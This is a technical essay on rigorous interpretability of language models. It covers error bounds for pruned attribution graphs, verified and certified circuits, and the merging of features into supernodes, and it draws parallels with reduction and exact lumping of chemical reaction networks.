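With an ordinary ReLU, the error in a feature's activation is never larger than the error in its input, so we can set $\varepsilon_t = \eta_t$ and continue to the next layer. The formula for $\eta_t$ assumes zero ablation. For mean or resampling ablation, the first sum contains the changes in the dropped nodes' contributions instead.

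We can test the bound on the four-node graph, in which a = 2, b = 1.5a, c = 0.5a and d = 2b + c. If a weak source g adds 0.2 to b, then b is 3.2 and d is 7.4. If we then drop g and c, the error in b is at most 0.2, and the error in d is at most 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. After the ablation d is 6, so its error equals the bound. If c contributed −1 to d instead of +1, the two errors would partly cancel, and the actual error would be 0.6, while the bound would still be 1.4.

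For a whole graph, one matrix inversion gives all the bounds at once. Let c be the list of dropped absolute contributions into each kept node, and |W| the matrix of absolute weights between kept nodes. Then

$$\varepsilon = c + |W|\,\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon = (I - |W|)^{-1} c$$

The influence calculation inverts a matrix of the same form, but its weights into each node are normalised to add up to 1, while the raw weights here can add up to more. If they add up to 2 at every layer, the bound doubles with each layer and reaches 1,024 times the original error after ten. The bound covers the worst case, and the actual error would usually grow much less because weights of opposite sign partly cancel.

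### Thresholds need a margin

The transcoder features of Ameisen and colleagues use a *JumpReLU* instead of an ordinary ReLU. When the input h passes the threshold θ, the activation jumps from zero to θ, so an arbitrarily small error in the input can cause a large error in the activation. The layered bound therefore needs an extra condition for every kept feature t:

$$h_t - \theta_t > \eta_t$$

Each active feature must be further above its threshold than the largest error that can reach it. In the example with g, if d has a threshold of 6.5, its input of 7.4 leaves a margin of 0.9, which is less than the possible error of 1.4. Dropping g and c lowers the input to 6 and switches d off, so the error in d is 7.4. With a threshold of 5, the margin would be 2.4, so the bound of 1.4 would hold.

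If a feature fails the condition, we can still get a bound by setting $\varepsilon_t$ to the larger of $\eta_t$ and the feature's whole activation. But this larger error can push later features past their thresholds too, and the bound soon becomes useless. It is usually better to restore the dropped nodes that contribute most to $\eta_t$ until the margin is large enough. Removing an inhibiting input can also switch on inactive features, so the researcher must either hold them at zero or check that they stay below their thresholds.

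Even when all margins are satisfied, the bound applies only to the local replacement model on one prompt. In the underlying model, the ablation would also change the attention patterns, normalisation and error nodes, which the local replacement model holds constant. By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most the bound plus the difference between the two models under the same ablation. The error nodes make that difference zero before the ablation but don't limit it afterwards, so researchers still have to measure it on the underlying model.

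### Guaranteed valid ranges for reaction networks

A proof for one prompt is of limited use, and chemists faced the same difficulty with reduced networks that they had checked only at single points. Oluwole and Green (2005), in *Rigorous error control in reacting flow simulations using reduced chemistry models*, showed how to find a whole range of conditions over which a reduced network stays within its error limit. They require

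$$\left|S_j^{\text{full}}(x) - S_j^{\text{red}}(x)\right| \le \text{tol}_j \quad \text{for every } x \in X \text{ and every } j$$

Here x describes the temperature, pressure and composition of the mixture, $S_j$ is the rate at which chemistry changes the temperature or the amount of species j, and $\text{tol}_j$ is the error limit. The set X is a box with lower and upper limits on the temperature and on the concentration of each species.

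Oluwole and Green find the box as follows:

1. Guess a box around a condition for which the reduced network is already known to work.
2. Calculate an upper bound on the error of each rate anywhere in the box.
3. If every bound is within its limit, accept the box. Otherwise shrink it, keeping the original condition inside, and try again.

If they need the network to cover the original box, they can use a larger reduced network instead of shrinking the box.

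The second step uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose the reduced network omits a reaction with the rate 3·c₁·c₂, where c₁ lies between 1 and 2 and c₂ between 0 and 0.1. The rate can't exceed 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.6 in this box. If the limit is 0.5, the box is too large, but reducing the maximum c₁ to 1.5 lowers the bound to 0.45.

Interval arithmetic never underestimates the error, but it can greatly overestimate it when a variable appears more than once. For example, if the error is x(1 − x) with x between 0 and 1, both factors lie between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1, although the true maximum is 0.25. Oluwole and Green reduce this problem by using Taylor expansions and bounding the remainder. Expanding around the midpoint with x = 0.5 + u turns the error into 0.25 − u², which contains u only once, so the upper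 bound becomes exactly 0.25.

They tested the method on a simulated one-dimensional methane flame. The full network had 53 species and 325 reactions. They prepared seven reduced networks with 0 to 272 reactions, and at each point the simulation used the smallest one whose valid range included the current conditions. If none qualified, it used the full network.

| Network | Reactions | Share of rate evaluations |
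|---|---|---|
| Two for the gas before ignition | 0 and 8 | 35% |
| One for the exhaust | 67 | 33% |
| Four for the flame front | 106 to 272 | 5% |
| Full network | 325 | 26% |

The simulation ran almost twice as fast as with the full network alone. When Oluwole and Green used its result as the starting point for the full network, the solution didn't change. They had built the seven networks for conditions near the final steady state, so some of the 26% may come from conditions on the way there. *Obtaining Accurate Solutions Using Reduced Chemical Kinetic Models*, a conference abstract from the same year, reports that the method also worked on a propane network with 94 species and 505 reactions.

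I would most like to see other methods copy the fallback to the full network. A simplified attribution graph could come with a range of activations for its features, and readers would go back to the full graph when a prompt produces activations outside that range.

### From errors in rates to errors in solutions

The guarantee for the methane flame is narrower than it may sound. In a steady state, the transport of heat and gas balances the chemistry, so the total rate of change is nearly zero. Oluwole and Green accept a solution with the full network if no total rate exceeds a limit δ. In the reduced simulation they use a stricter limit δ′ and require

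$$\delta' + \text{tol} \le \delta$$

The rates in the two networks differ by at most tol, so any steady state of the reduced simulation also passes the test for the full one. In the methane flame, δ′ and tol were both 50, and δ was 100.

This doesn't prove that the two solutions are close together. Suppose a quantity x changes at the rate 0.01(10 − x), so its true steady state is 10. At x = 0 the rate is only 0.1, so a limit of 0.1 would accept 0 as a steady state. The measured agreement between the two flames is good evidence that nothing like this happened, but it isn't proof.

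Errors can also build up while a mixture changes. If the rates of two networks differ by at most ε, and small differences between their states grow by a factor of at most $e^{Lt}$ in time t, a standard inequality limits the difference between the solutions to

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,(e^{Lt} - 1)}{L}$$

During ignition L is large, so even a small ε can lead to an enormous bound. Errors that grow through the layers of a language model pose the same problem, although the number of layers is fixed.

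Oxberry, Mitsos and colleagues point out in *Range-Constrained Simultaneous Reaction and Species Elimination in Kinetic Mechanisms* that checking a finite number of conditions can't provide even the starting point for such a bound. A reduced network that meets its limits at every tested condition may violate them between those conditions, possibly after a single time step of the simulation.

When nodes in an attribution graph have thresholds, a simplified graph can pass tests at some inputs and fail at inputs between them. If d has a threshold of 6.5 in the four-node graph without g, dropping c changes the input of d from 3.5a to 3a. At a = 1, d is off in both the full and simplified graphs, so the error is zero. At a = 2.5, d is active in both, with values of 8.75 and 7.5, so the error is 1.25. If we accept errors of up to 1.5, both tests pass. But at a = 2, the full graph gives 7 and the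 simplified graph gives 0. The simplified graph fails in this way for every a between about 1.86 and 2.17, and tests outside that range would not reveal the failure.

To avoid such gaps, Oxberry and colleagues propose choosing the reduced network and guaranteeing its range in one step. Each reaction and each species gets a variable that is 1 if it is kept and 0 if it is removed. A solver then minimises the number of species while keeping the error in every rate within set limits throughout the box. It may remove a species only if it also removes all of that species' reactions. Since a box contains infinitely many conditions, the solver uses interval bounds that overestimate the error. The resulting network is certain to meet the limits, but a smaller one might also have met them. Oxberry and colleagues add that little theory yet exists for turning limits on rates into limits on the final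 solution.

### Compact proofs of a model's accuracy

For neural networks, the surest proof is to run the model on every possible input, which is feasible only for very small models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a model makes shorter proofs possible. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

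In these models, the attention head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the number one below it, and copies what it attends to into the output. Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into programs that calculate a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights. The programs assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values that hurt the model most. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*, in contrast to replacing the unexplained parts with zeros or averages.

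| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplify the direct path from input to output, with a crude error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

All five figures are correct lower bounds for the same models. The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. It works because a mathematical property of the attention head guarantees that if the model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the sequences that mix those numbers. The third proof takes 16 times fewer operations than the second, but its bound is 25 points lower.

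The refinement that raises the bound from 34.9% to 70.2% partly solves a problem we have already met in interval arithmetic. Suppose a model adds y and −y, where y lies between 0 and 1. The sum is always zero, but taking the worst value of each term separately gives 0 + (−1) = −1. Gross and colleagues avoid some of this error by moving the part of the second term that depends on y into the first before taking the worst case.

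The bounds were tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to assess explanations found by any other method, since a good explanation should allow a short proof of a tight bound.

It worries me how quickly the bounds deteriorate even in this tiny model. One of its matrices, which determines the attention, consists almost entirely of a single pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next. Approximating the whole matrix by this pattern causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated the four matrices that are multiplied to produce it, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't add up across a network. If so, rigorous bounds for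 large attribution graphs will mostly be too loose to use. They suggest arguments about typical errors as a possible alternative.

### Verified circuits

A more recent approach proves the error limit with a *neural network verifier*, a program that determines whether any input in a given range can lead to a forbidden output. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use one to find circuits in image classifiers. The full network and the circuit receive the same input, and the verifier checks whether any small change to the pixels of given images can make their outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ. The algorithm starts with the full network and removes components one at a time, as long as the verifier confirms that the circuit still meets the tolerance.

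For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with sampled inputs instead of the verifier and checked how many of the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the range, as all the verified circuits did.

| Images | Components, sampled | Sampled circuits that hold | Components, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
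| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The circuits with a guarantee had at most three or four more components than the sampled circuits, so the sampled circuits failed because they lacked only a few components. But finding circuits with a guarantee took thousands of times as long as sampling, which took less than a second per circuit.

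Hadad and colleagues also verified circuits against changes in the ablation value. They let the components outside the circuit take any values they reach on inputs in the range, instead of fixing them at zero or their averages. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation stayed within the tolerance, which is strong evidence that a circuit's faithfulness under one ablation value is a poor guide to its faithfulness under others. The verified circuits were about the same size, or smaller on MNIST, but each CIFAR-10 circuit took about an hour and a half.

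Current verifiers can't handle large language models, as Hadad and colleagues acknowledge. A local replacement model should be easier to verify than the underlying model, because freezing the attention leaves only the features' thresholds as nonlinearities. One would also have to choose the range over which the error limit holds. Small changes to pixels make sense for images, but text consists of separate tokens, so a range of feature activations seems more natural.

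### Certified stability

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) certify that a component's membership in a circuit doesn't depend on a few examples in the dataset. They don't certify a limit on the circuit's error. They run an existing discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the data, leaving out each example with probability p. A component enters the circuit if the method selects it in more than a fraction τ of the subsets, with 99.9% statistical confidence.

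The guarantee covers up to r insertions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

A random subset omits all r changed examples with probability $p^r$, and in that case the change makes no difference. The share of subsets that select the component can therefore fall by at most $1 - p^r$. It stays above one half if $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 0.5$, and solving for r gives the formula. With Anani and colleagues' usual settings for images, τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is only 1. They reach r values up to 59 on larger datasets, but at τ = 0.95, r = 59 requires omitting about 99% of the examples from each subset.

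Anani and colleagues guarantee that the decision about a component won't change, but this argument proves only that a majority of subsets would still select the component. For instance, a discovery method might always select a component unless the subset contains one particular new example. Adding that example would lower the share of subsets that select the component from 100% to 60%, which is still a majority but below the 95% needed to include it in the circuit.

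The method is still practical, since it works on GPT-2 small and takes only about 2.4 times as long as running the discovery method once. For indirect object identification, the certified circuit contained 12.9% of the model's edges, compared with 30% for the ordinary method, and both circuits solved the task perfectly. On a task about comparing years, the certified circuit contained 1% of the edges and the ordinary one 4%. The method can detect edges that depend on a few unusual prompts because it varies the data, whereas CIRCUS varies the analyst's thresholds.

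The certificate doesn't limit how much the circuit can differ from the model. On a set of difficult photographs, an image classifier recognised 7% of the objects, while its certified circuits, one for each kind of object, recognised 94%. Anani and colleagues count this as an improvement, and for recognising objects it is. But the circuits succeed where the classifier fails, so they are badly wrong as descriptions of what it does with those photographs.

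### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

The smallest circuit that meets a given error limit can be hard to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of this problem are intractable for multilayer perceptrons. Even finding a circuit of limited size that reproduces the output on a single input is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The difficulty remains in shallower networks, and many of the problems are also hard to approximate. These are worst-case results, so finding a circuit in a particular network may still be easy.

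It is always feasible to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which works but would stop working without at least one of its components. If we remove components from the full network one by one, in any order, the circuit must stop working at some step, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. The circuit just before that step is quasi-minimal. Binary search finds such a step in about 13 tests for a graph with 4,700 nodes. But the circuit may still contain any number of unnecessary components.

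Hadad and colleagues distinguish three stronger goals, and a small example shows how they differ. Let a network have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six components:

| Component | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | 0 |

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, and the output is the XOR of all six components. Equal values cancel, so the output is x₂.

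- The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is *locally minimal*, because removing any one component changes the output. Yet v₂ and v₃ can go together.
- The circuit {v₂, v₄} is *subset-minimal*, because no group of its components can go.
- The circuit {v₁} is *cardinally minimal*, because no working circuit is smaller.

Chemists who remove one species at a time can get stuck with a model where no single species can be removed but a group could be. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass of one-at-a-time removal finds a subset-minimal circuit, meaning one that contains no smaller working circuit, if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The XOR network violates this condition because {v₁} works but adding v₂ breaks it. The condition holds under their combined guarantee for inputs and ablation values, provided that the ablation range includes the input range and allows any mixture of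 the components' possible values. A stricter error test can therefore make it easier to find a small circuit.

They can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest possible, provided that adding components never breaks a working circuit. Under that condition, if ablating a small group of components in the full network breaks the output, no circuit that contains none of them can work. Every working circuit must therefore include at least one member of each such group. This means no working circuit can be smaller than the smallest set with a member from every group, and some of the circuits they found were exactly that size.

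Proving that a single part is unnecessary can be hard too. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studies which inputs can be removed from a system without changing any of its decisions. If a compact program computes the decisions, checking whether even one input can be removed is coNP-complete. One counterexample is enough to show that it can't, but confirming that it can may require ruling out exponentially many possible counterexamples.

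Simas illustrates the difference between tests and proofs with a digit classifier that receives an image as 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every decision on 510 test images, but 15 were needed to do so on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas found two images that differ only in the blocks the smaller set omits but receive different predictions.

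Restricting the inputs can also make it ambiguous which nodes to keep. If two sensors always show the same value on those inputs, either one is enough. If other inputs make their values differ, the system may need a particular one, or both. The same applies to features that always occur together on the prompts a researcher tests.

Simas could check all 4.3 billion images because the classifier was a decision tree. Each of its final branches covers a box of possible inputs with a single prediction, so comparing the boxes was enough. Removing blocks is safe for every possible image exactly when no two boxes with different predictions overlap on all the remaining blocks.

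## When several nodes can be merged into one

Even after pruning, an attribution graph often contains several features that play similar roles. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on twelve prompts that it completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features from larger transcoders seemed to be even more specialised. A reader who wants to know why the model said "during" can usually ignore these distinctions, so researchers merge such features into a supernode that stands in for all of them. This works only if it doesn't matter which of the merged features are active.

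### How researchers make supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues group features into supernodes by hand. Depending on the mechanism they want to illustrate, they look for features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. The members can be only loosely related. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the supernode for Jordan also contains features for other celebrities and one feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name.

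The edge from a source supernode S to a target supernode T is a weighted average over the members of T:

$$E_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} o_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{s \to t}}{\sum_{t \in T} o_t}$$

Here $A'_{s \to t}$ is the edge from s to t as a share of t's total input, and $o_t$ is the share of t's input from outside T, so a member that mostly repeats another member's signal gets less weight. Suppose T has two members. Member t₁ gets 60% of its input from S and the rest from other supernodes, so its o is 1. Member t₂ gets 10% from S, 50% from t₁ and 40% from elsewhere outside T, so its o is 0.5. The edge from S to T is then (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1)/1.5 ≈ 0.43, while a plain average would give 0.35.

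The formula gives a number for any grouping, whether or not the grouping makes sense. Ameisen and colleagues call the grouping "inherently somewhat subjective" and leave readers to judge how coherent the supernodes are instead of measuring it. They also tried to cluster features automatically, by decoder vectors or by edges, but no automated method produced all the groupings they needed.

### Automated grouping

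Annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, so several groups have tried again to automate it. Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), use a language model to write short prompts related to the original prompt. They record how each feature responds to these prompts, then merge features that get the same name and role into supernodes. A circuit typically ends up with 30 to 50 supernodes.

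The grouping is scored with versions of replacement and completeness that treat only grouped features as explained. These scores depend on which features are grouped, but not on which supernode each one belongs to. Randomly shuffling the grouped features among the supernodes would leave both scores unchanged, so they don't measure how well the features are grouped.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) groups features by their descriptions. GPT-5 mini describes each feature using five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named supernodes, assigns the remaining features in batches, and finally merges supernodes that have the same meaning. This costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

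Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B that people had annotated. They used two tests with a language model as the judge. In the first, the judge reads the description of a supernode and must pick its member from ten features, so chance accuracy is 10%. In the second, it must pick the five texts out of ten that activate a member, so chance accuracy is 50%.

| Grouping | Features per supernode | Member found | Texts found |
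|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automated, 50 most influential features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automated, 100 most influential features | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automated, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The automated supernodes are at least as easy to recognise from their descriptions as the human ones, partly because Patel and colleagues formed them from descriptions. The scores didn't fall when the average supernode grew to 26 members, so they can't be used to detect supernodes that contain too much. The wrong answers in both tests come from ungrouped features, so neither test checks whether two supernodes should have been merged or one should have been split.

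Descriptions can also hide what a feature does. When studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that one feature represented a sum ending in 5, but it was a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. The two kinds of feature look alike in example texts but belong to different steps of the calculation. When Patel and colleagues applied their method to arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

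*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses measured effects instead. It gives each unit an *attribution profile* made up of two lists. One list shows how much each token of the prompt contributes to the unit's activation, and the other shows how much the unit contributes to each candidate output. Two units count as similar only if both lists are similar, on average over the prompts where both units appear. An algorithm then clusters the units, although a person chooses the number of clusters.

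Arora and colleagues say that units in a good supernode should have similar roles and should not have opposite effects on the output, because these would cancel when someone steers the cluster. The cluster also should not be so large that it dominates the graph. They tested the method on neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using questions about state capitals. With 64 clusters, no pair within a cluster had opposite effects on every output, compared with 10.3% of pairs under a standard clustering method.

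However, the clusters were poorly separated. The silhouette score measures how much closer a neuron is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was only 0.19 with 64 clusters and 0.07 with 16, so many neurons would have fitted almost as well into a neighbouring cluster.

Patel and colleagues tested their supernodes by asking Gemma 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to work out an intermediate fact (in this case, Texas). Their method found a supernode for this fact in 97 of the 100 graphs. Of the other three graphs, two contained relevant features that the method had missed, and one contained none. Setting all the features in the supernode to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. This is good evidence that the supernode as a whole affects the answer,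 but it doesn't show whether the features belong together.

### What steering a whole supernode can't test

If features p and q both have an activation of 1, with weights of 3 and 1 into a target t, the target receives 3 + 1 = 4. Merging p and q gives one node with an activation of p + q = 2. This node needs a weight of 2, the average of 3 and 1, to deliver the same 4.

| Change | p | q | True input of t | Merged graph |
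|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Both set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both doubled | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Both reversed | −1 | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| Only p set to zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only q set to zero | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| p doubled, q set to zero | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The true input is 3p + q and the merged graph gives 2(p + q), so the error is p − q. The error is zero whenever the activations p and q are equal, and it stays zero if both are multiplied by the same factor.

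The same thing happens with any group. If its members have activations $a_i$ and weights $w_i$ into a target, the merged weight that fits the prompt is $\bar{w} = \sum a_i w_i / \sum a_i$. Multiplying every activation by m gives

$$\sum_i (m\,a_i)\,w_i = m\,\bar{w} \sum_i a_i = \bar{w} \sum_i (m\,a_i)$$

The merged edge is therefore correct for every m, even if the members have nothing in common. If the weights were 5 and −1 instead of 3 and 1, p and q would have opposite effects on t. The merged weight would still be 2, and the merged graph would still pass every test that scales p and q by the same factor. Steering a whole supernode by one factor therefore can't test whether its direct edges were merged correctly.

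This is how researchers usually steer supernodes. Patel and colleagues multiply by 0 or 2, while Ameisen and colleagues typically multiply by −1 and sometimes by larger negative factors. Ameisen and colleagues mention a related weakness, which is that steering with attention frozen is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because the experiment uses the same linear weights as the graph. The experiment really tests indirect effects, such as whether suppressing A weakens C because it weakens B.

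Members of a supernode change separately in practice. Across the twelve prompts that end in "during", the active features varied from prompt to prompt, so an edge that is correct on one prompt can be wrong on another, even if the model uses the same concept in both.

It is easy to limit the size of this error. If activations can't be negative and the merged weight lies between the smallest and largest weights in the group, the error is at most

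$$(w_{\max} - w_{\min}) \sum_i a_i$$

Choosing the midpoint between the smallest and largest weights halves this limit. For p and q the midpoint is 2, so the error is at most p + q, and it equals p + q when one of them is off. Researchers could report the spread of weights alongside each supernode edge without new experiments, because the weights are already in the graph.

A weighted sum can be more accurate than a plain one. A merged node with the value 3p + q predicts t exactly for any p and q. But if another target u receives p + 2q, the merged node's value doesn't determine what u receives. That value is 4 both when p and q are 1 and when p is 0 and q is 4, but u receives 3 in the first case and 8 in the second. One merged node is enough for all targets only if the members' outgoing weights are proportional, for example 3 and 1 into t and 6 and 2 into u. The similarity measure in ADAG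 comes close to checking this, because it compares the pattern of each unit's effects and ignores their overall size. However, it compares only effects on the final outputs, so units that reach those outputs by different routes can still seem alike.

### Exact lumping

Chemists call a merger *exact lumping* if the merged variables obey equations of their own. Let x be the list of concentrations, which change at the rate $\dot{x} = f(x)$, and let L be a matrix that turns them into a shorter list y = Lx. Lumping is exact if there is a function g such that

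$$L f(x) = g(Lx) \quad \text{for every } x$$

or $Lf = g \circ L$ for short. The merged variables then change at the rate $\dot{y} = g(y)$, which no longer involves the original ones. As in causal abstraction, it must make no difference whether we merge before or after the calculation.

*A large-scale assessment of exact lumping of quantitative models* (Perez-Verona, Tribastone and Vandin, 2021) gives an example with five species. S₁ turns into S₅ at a rate of 2 or into two units of S₃ at a rate of 1. S₂ turns into S₃ at a rate of 2 or into two units of S₅ at a rate of 1. Each therefore disappears at a total rate of 3, and each produces both S₃ and S₅ at a rate of 2. As a result, the rest of the network is affected only by the total amount of S₁ and S₂, not by how that total is divided between them.

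S₃ and S₄ can also be merged. Both destroy S₅ at the same rate, and when S₄ does so it turns into S₃, which leaves their sum unchanged. With y₁ = S₁ + S₂, y₂ = S₃ + S₄ and y₃ = S₅, the five equations become three:

$$\dot{y}_1 = -3y_1, \qquad \dot{y}_2 = 2y_1, \qquad \dot{y}_3 = 2y_1 - 3\,y_2\,y_3$$

These equations give the correct sums at all times and for any starting concentrations, but we can't use them to find how much of y₁ is S₁.

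The same condition applies to a layered graph, in which f computes the next layer from the current one. Suppose we replace the features in a group S with their sum, and the features in a later group T with theirs. Without thresholds, the part of T's total that comes from S is

$$\sum_{s \in S} \Big( \sum_{t \in T} w_{s \to t} \Big)\, a_s$$

This depends only on the sum of the activations if the inner bracket is the same for every s. All members of S must therefore have the same total weight into T, and into every other later group. Eilertsen, Romanovski and colleagues prove the corresponding rule for reaction networks in *Lumping of reaction networks* (2026).

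The weights into the members of T may differ. If p has weights of 2 and 1 into the two members of T, and q has weights of 0 and 3, both have a total of 3, so T's sum is always 3(p + q). But if T contains only one feature, p and q must have equal weights into it. This condition is much stricter than requiring that the members of a supernode affect later nodes in the same direction. The three "Digital" features in the acronym graph meet the looser condition, but they could be merged into a plain sum only if each had the same weight per unit of activation.

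### Thresholds break the sum

The condition on weights is enough only when the graph is linear. Suppose two features, r and s, each have a threshold of 1 and have equal outgoing weights. If each receives an input of 0.9, both stay off and their activations add up to 0. If r receives 1.8 and s receives nothing, r switches on and their activations add up to 1.8. The total input is 1.8 in both cases, so no rule that uses only the total input can give the correct summed activation for both.

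An ordinary ReLU, with its threshold at zero, has the same problem. Inputs of 2 and −2 produce a total activation of 2, while two inputs of zero produce none, even though both pairs sum to zero. This happens because the members switch on and off separately. If every member stays far enough above its threshold to remain on, the summed input again determines the total activation.

Nodes can also be merged if they always switch together, and chemists have a separate kind of lumping for this case. Perez-Verona and colleagues distinguish *forward equivalence*, the kind described so far, from *backward equivalence*, which merges species whose concentrations are equal at all times. In their example, S₁ and S₂ both decay at a rate of 3, so if they start equal they stay equal, and each can be calculated from the merged model as half of the sum. The merged model is wrong if they start with different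 concentrations.

For features, backward equivalence means that the members always receive the same input and have the same threshold. The members then switch on together, so their thresholds don't make the merge inaccurate, and their outgoing weights can differ by any amount. If p and q always have the same activation, an average weight of 2 is exact. A supernode of near-duplicates, such as the Copenhagen features that strengthen each other from layer to layer, could meet this condition, but a supernode for "during" whose members are active on different prompts could not.

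If researchers merge nodes because their outgoing weights are similar, they should compare those weights and check the thresholds. If they merge nodes because their activations are similar, they should compare the activations over many prompts, and they shouldn't use the merged graph to predict the effect of changing only one of the merged nodes.

### How often exact lumping is possible

Perez-Verona and colleagues tried several kinds of exact lumping on models of biological processes from the public BioModels database. They report 579 models in the abstract but 574 in the detailed results. About 64% could be made smaller without any error, 23% could not, and for the rest the software failed or ran out of time.

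This share overstates how many models can be usefully simplified. The database doesn't record which quantities each modeller cares about, so the forward reductions started with all species in one group and split it only where the equations required. They may have merged the quantity a model was built to predict with others. In an extreme case from *Minimization of Dynamical Systems over Monoids* (2022), the greatest possible reduction of one model left a single variable with no physical meaning, whereas a reduction that preserved the model's output needed 189 variables.

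Eilertsen and colleagues explain why exact lumping is rarer than the survey suggests. They prove that if a reduction has to survive arbitrary small changes in the rate constants, only two obvious kinds are left: leaving out species that don't affect any reaction, and using totals that never change. Everything else requires the rate constants to satisfy an exact equation. In their simplest example, X₁ turns into X₂ at a rate k and X₂ decays at a rate ℓ:

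$$\dot{x}_1 = -k\,x_1, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = k\,x_1 - \ell\,x_2$$

We can always study x₁ alone, because its equation doesn't contain x₂. But the combination ax₁ + x₂ can be described by an equation that contains no other variable only if a = k/(k − ℓ). With k = 2 and ℓ = 1, a = 2 and 2x₁ + x₂ decays at a rate of 1. If k were 2.1, the equation for 2x₁ + x₂ would also need x₁ or x₂.

Models written by people often satisfy such equations, because modellers give similar reactions the same rate. In *Optimality-preserving reduction of controlled chemical reaction networks*, Larsen, Toller and colleagues (2026) describe a molecule with two binding sites. If the sites behave alike, only the number of occupied sites matters, so the two forms with one occupied site can be merged. Larsen and colleagues prove that this merger can stay exact even while someone adjusts the reaction rates to reach a goal,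 if the limits on those adjustments are also the same for both sites. They also examined models of epidemics on 1,558 real networks and found that 681 allowed no merging. They attribute the large number that did allow it to symmetries, which are common in nature.

Language model weights aren't designed to be equal, so two features will practically never have exactly the same total weight into every later group. In attribution graphs, exact lumping is therefore mainly useful as a standard for measuring deviations.

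### Keeping the quantities that matter

In *constrained lumping*, the analyst chooses an observable to preserve, which may be one variable or a weighted sum of several, and merges variables only in ways that still allow it to be calculated. *Approximate Constrained Lumping of Chemical Reaction Networks* (Leguizamon-Robayo, Jiménez-Pastor and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three variables, in which x₂ and x₃ are merged into x₂ + 2x₃. The merged model can still be used to calculate 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃, but not x₁ + x₂ + x₃, because the separate values of x₂ and x₃ are lost.

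The method for finding such a reduction works backwards from the observable:

1. Start with the observable as the only merged variable.
2. Find out which combinations of the original variables affect its rate of change.
3. If a combination can't be calculated from the merged variables so far, add it to them.
4. Do the same for every variable added, until nothing new appears.

In the example with X₁ and X₂, someone who wants to observe x₁ can leave out x₂, because the rate of x₁ depends only on x₁ itself. But someone who wants to observe x₂ has to include x₁ as well, which gives the full model.

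If a single output is the only observable, a layered attribution graph without thresholds can be reduced to one number per layer, the weighted sum of that layer's features that determines the output. For the features p and q with target t, this number is 3p + q. The reduced graph would predict the output perfectly, even if someone changed the features one at a time, but it would be useless as an explanation because each node would mix every feature in its layer. An explanation in which "Texas" is an intermediate step toward "Austin" should therefore treat "Texas" as an observable too, so that the merged graph has to predict both.

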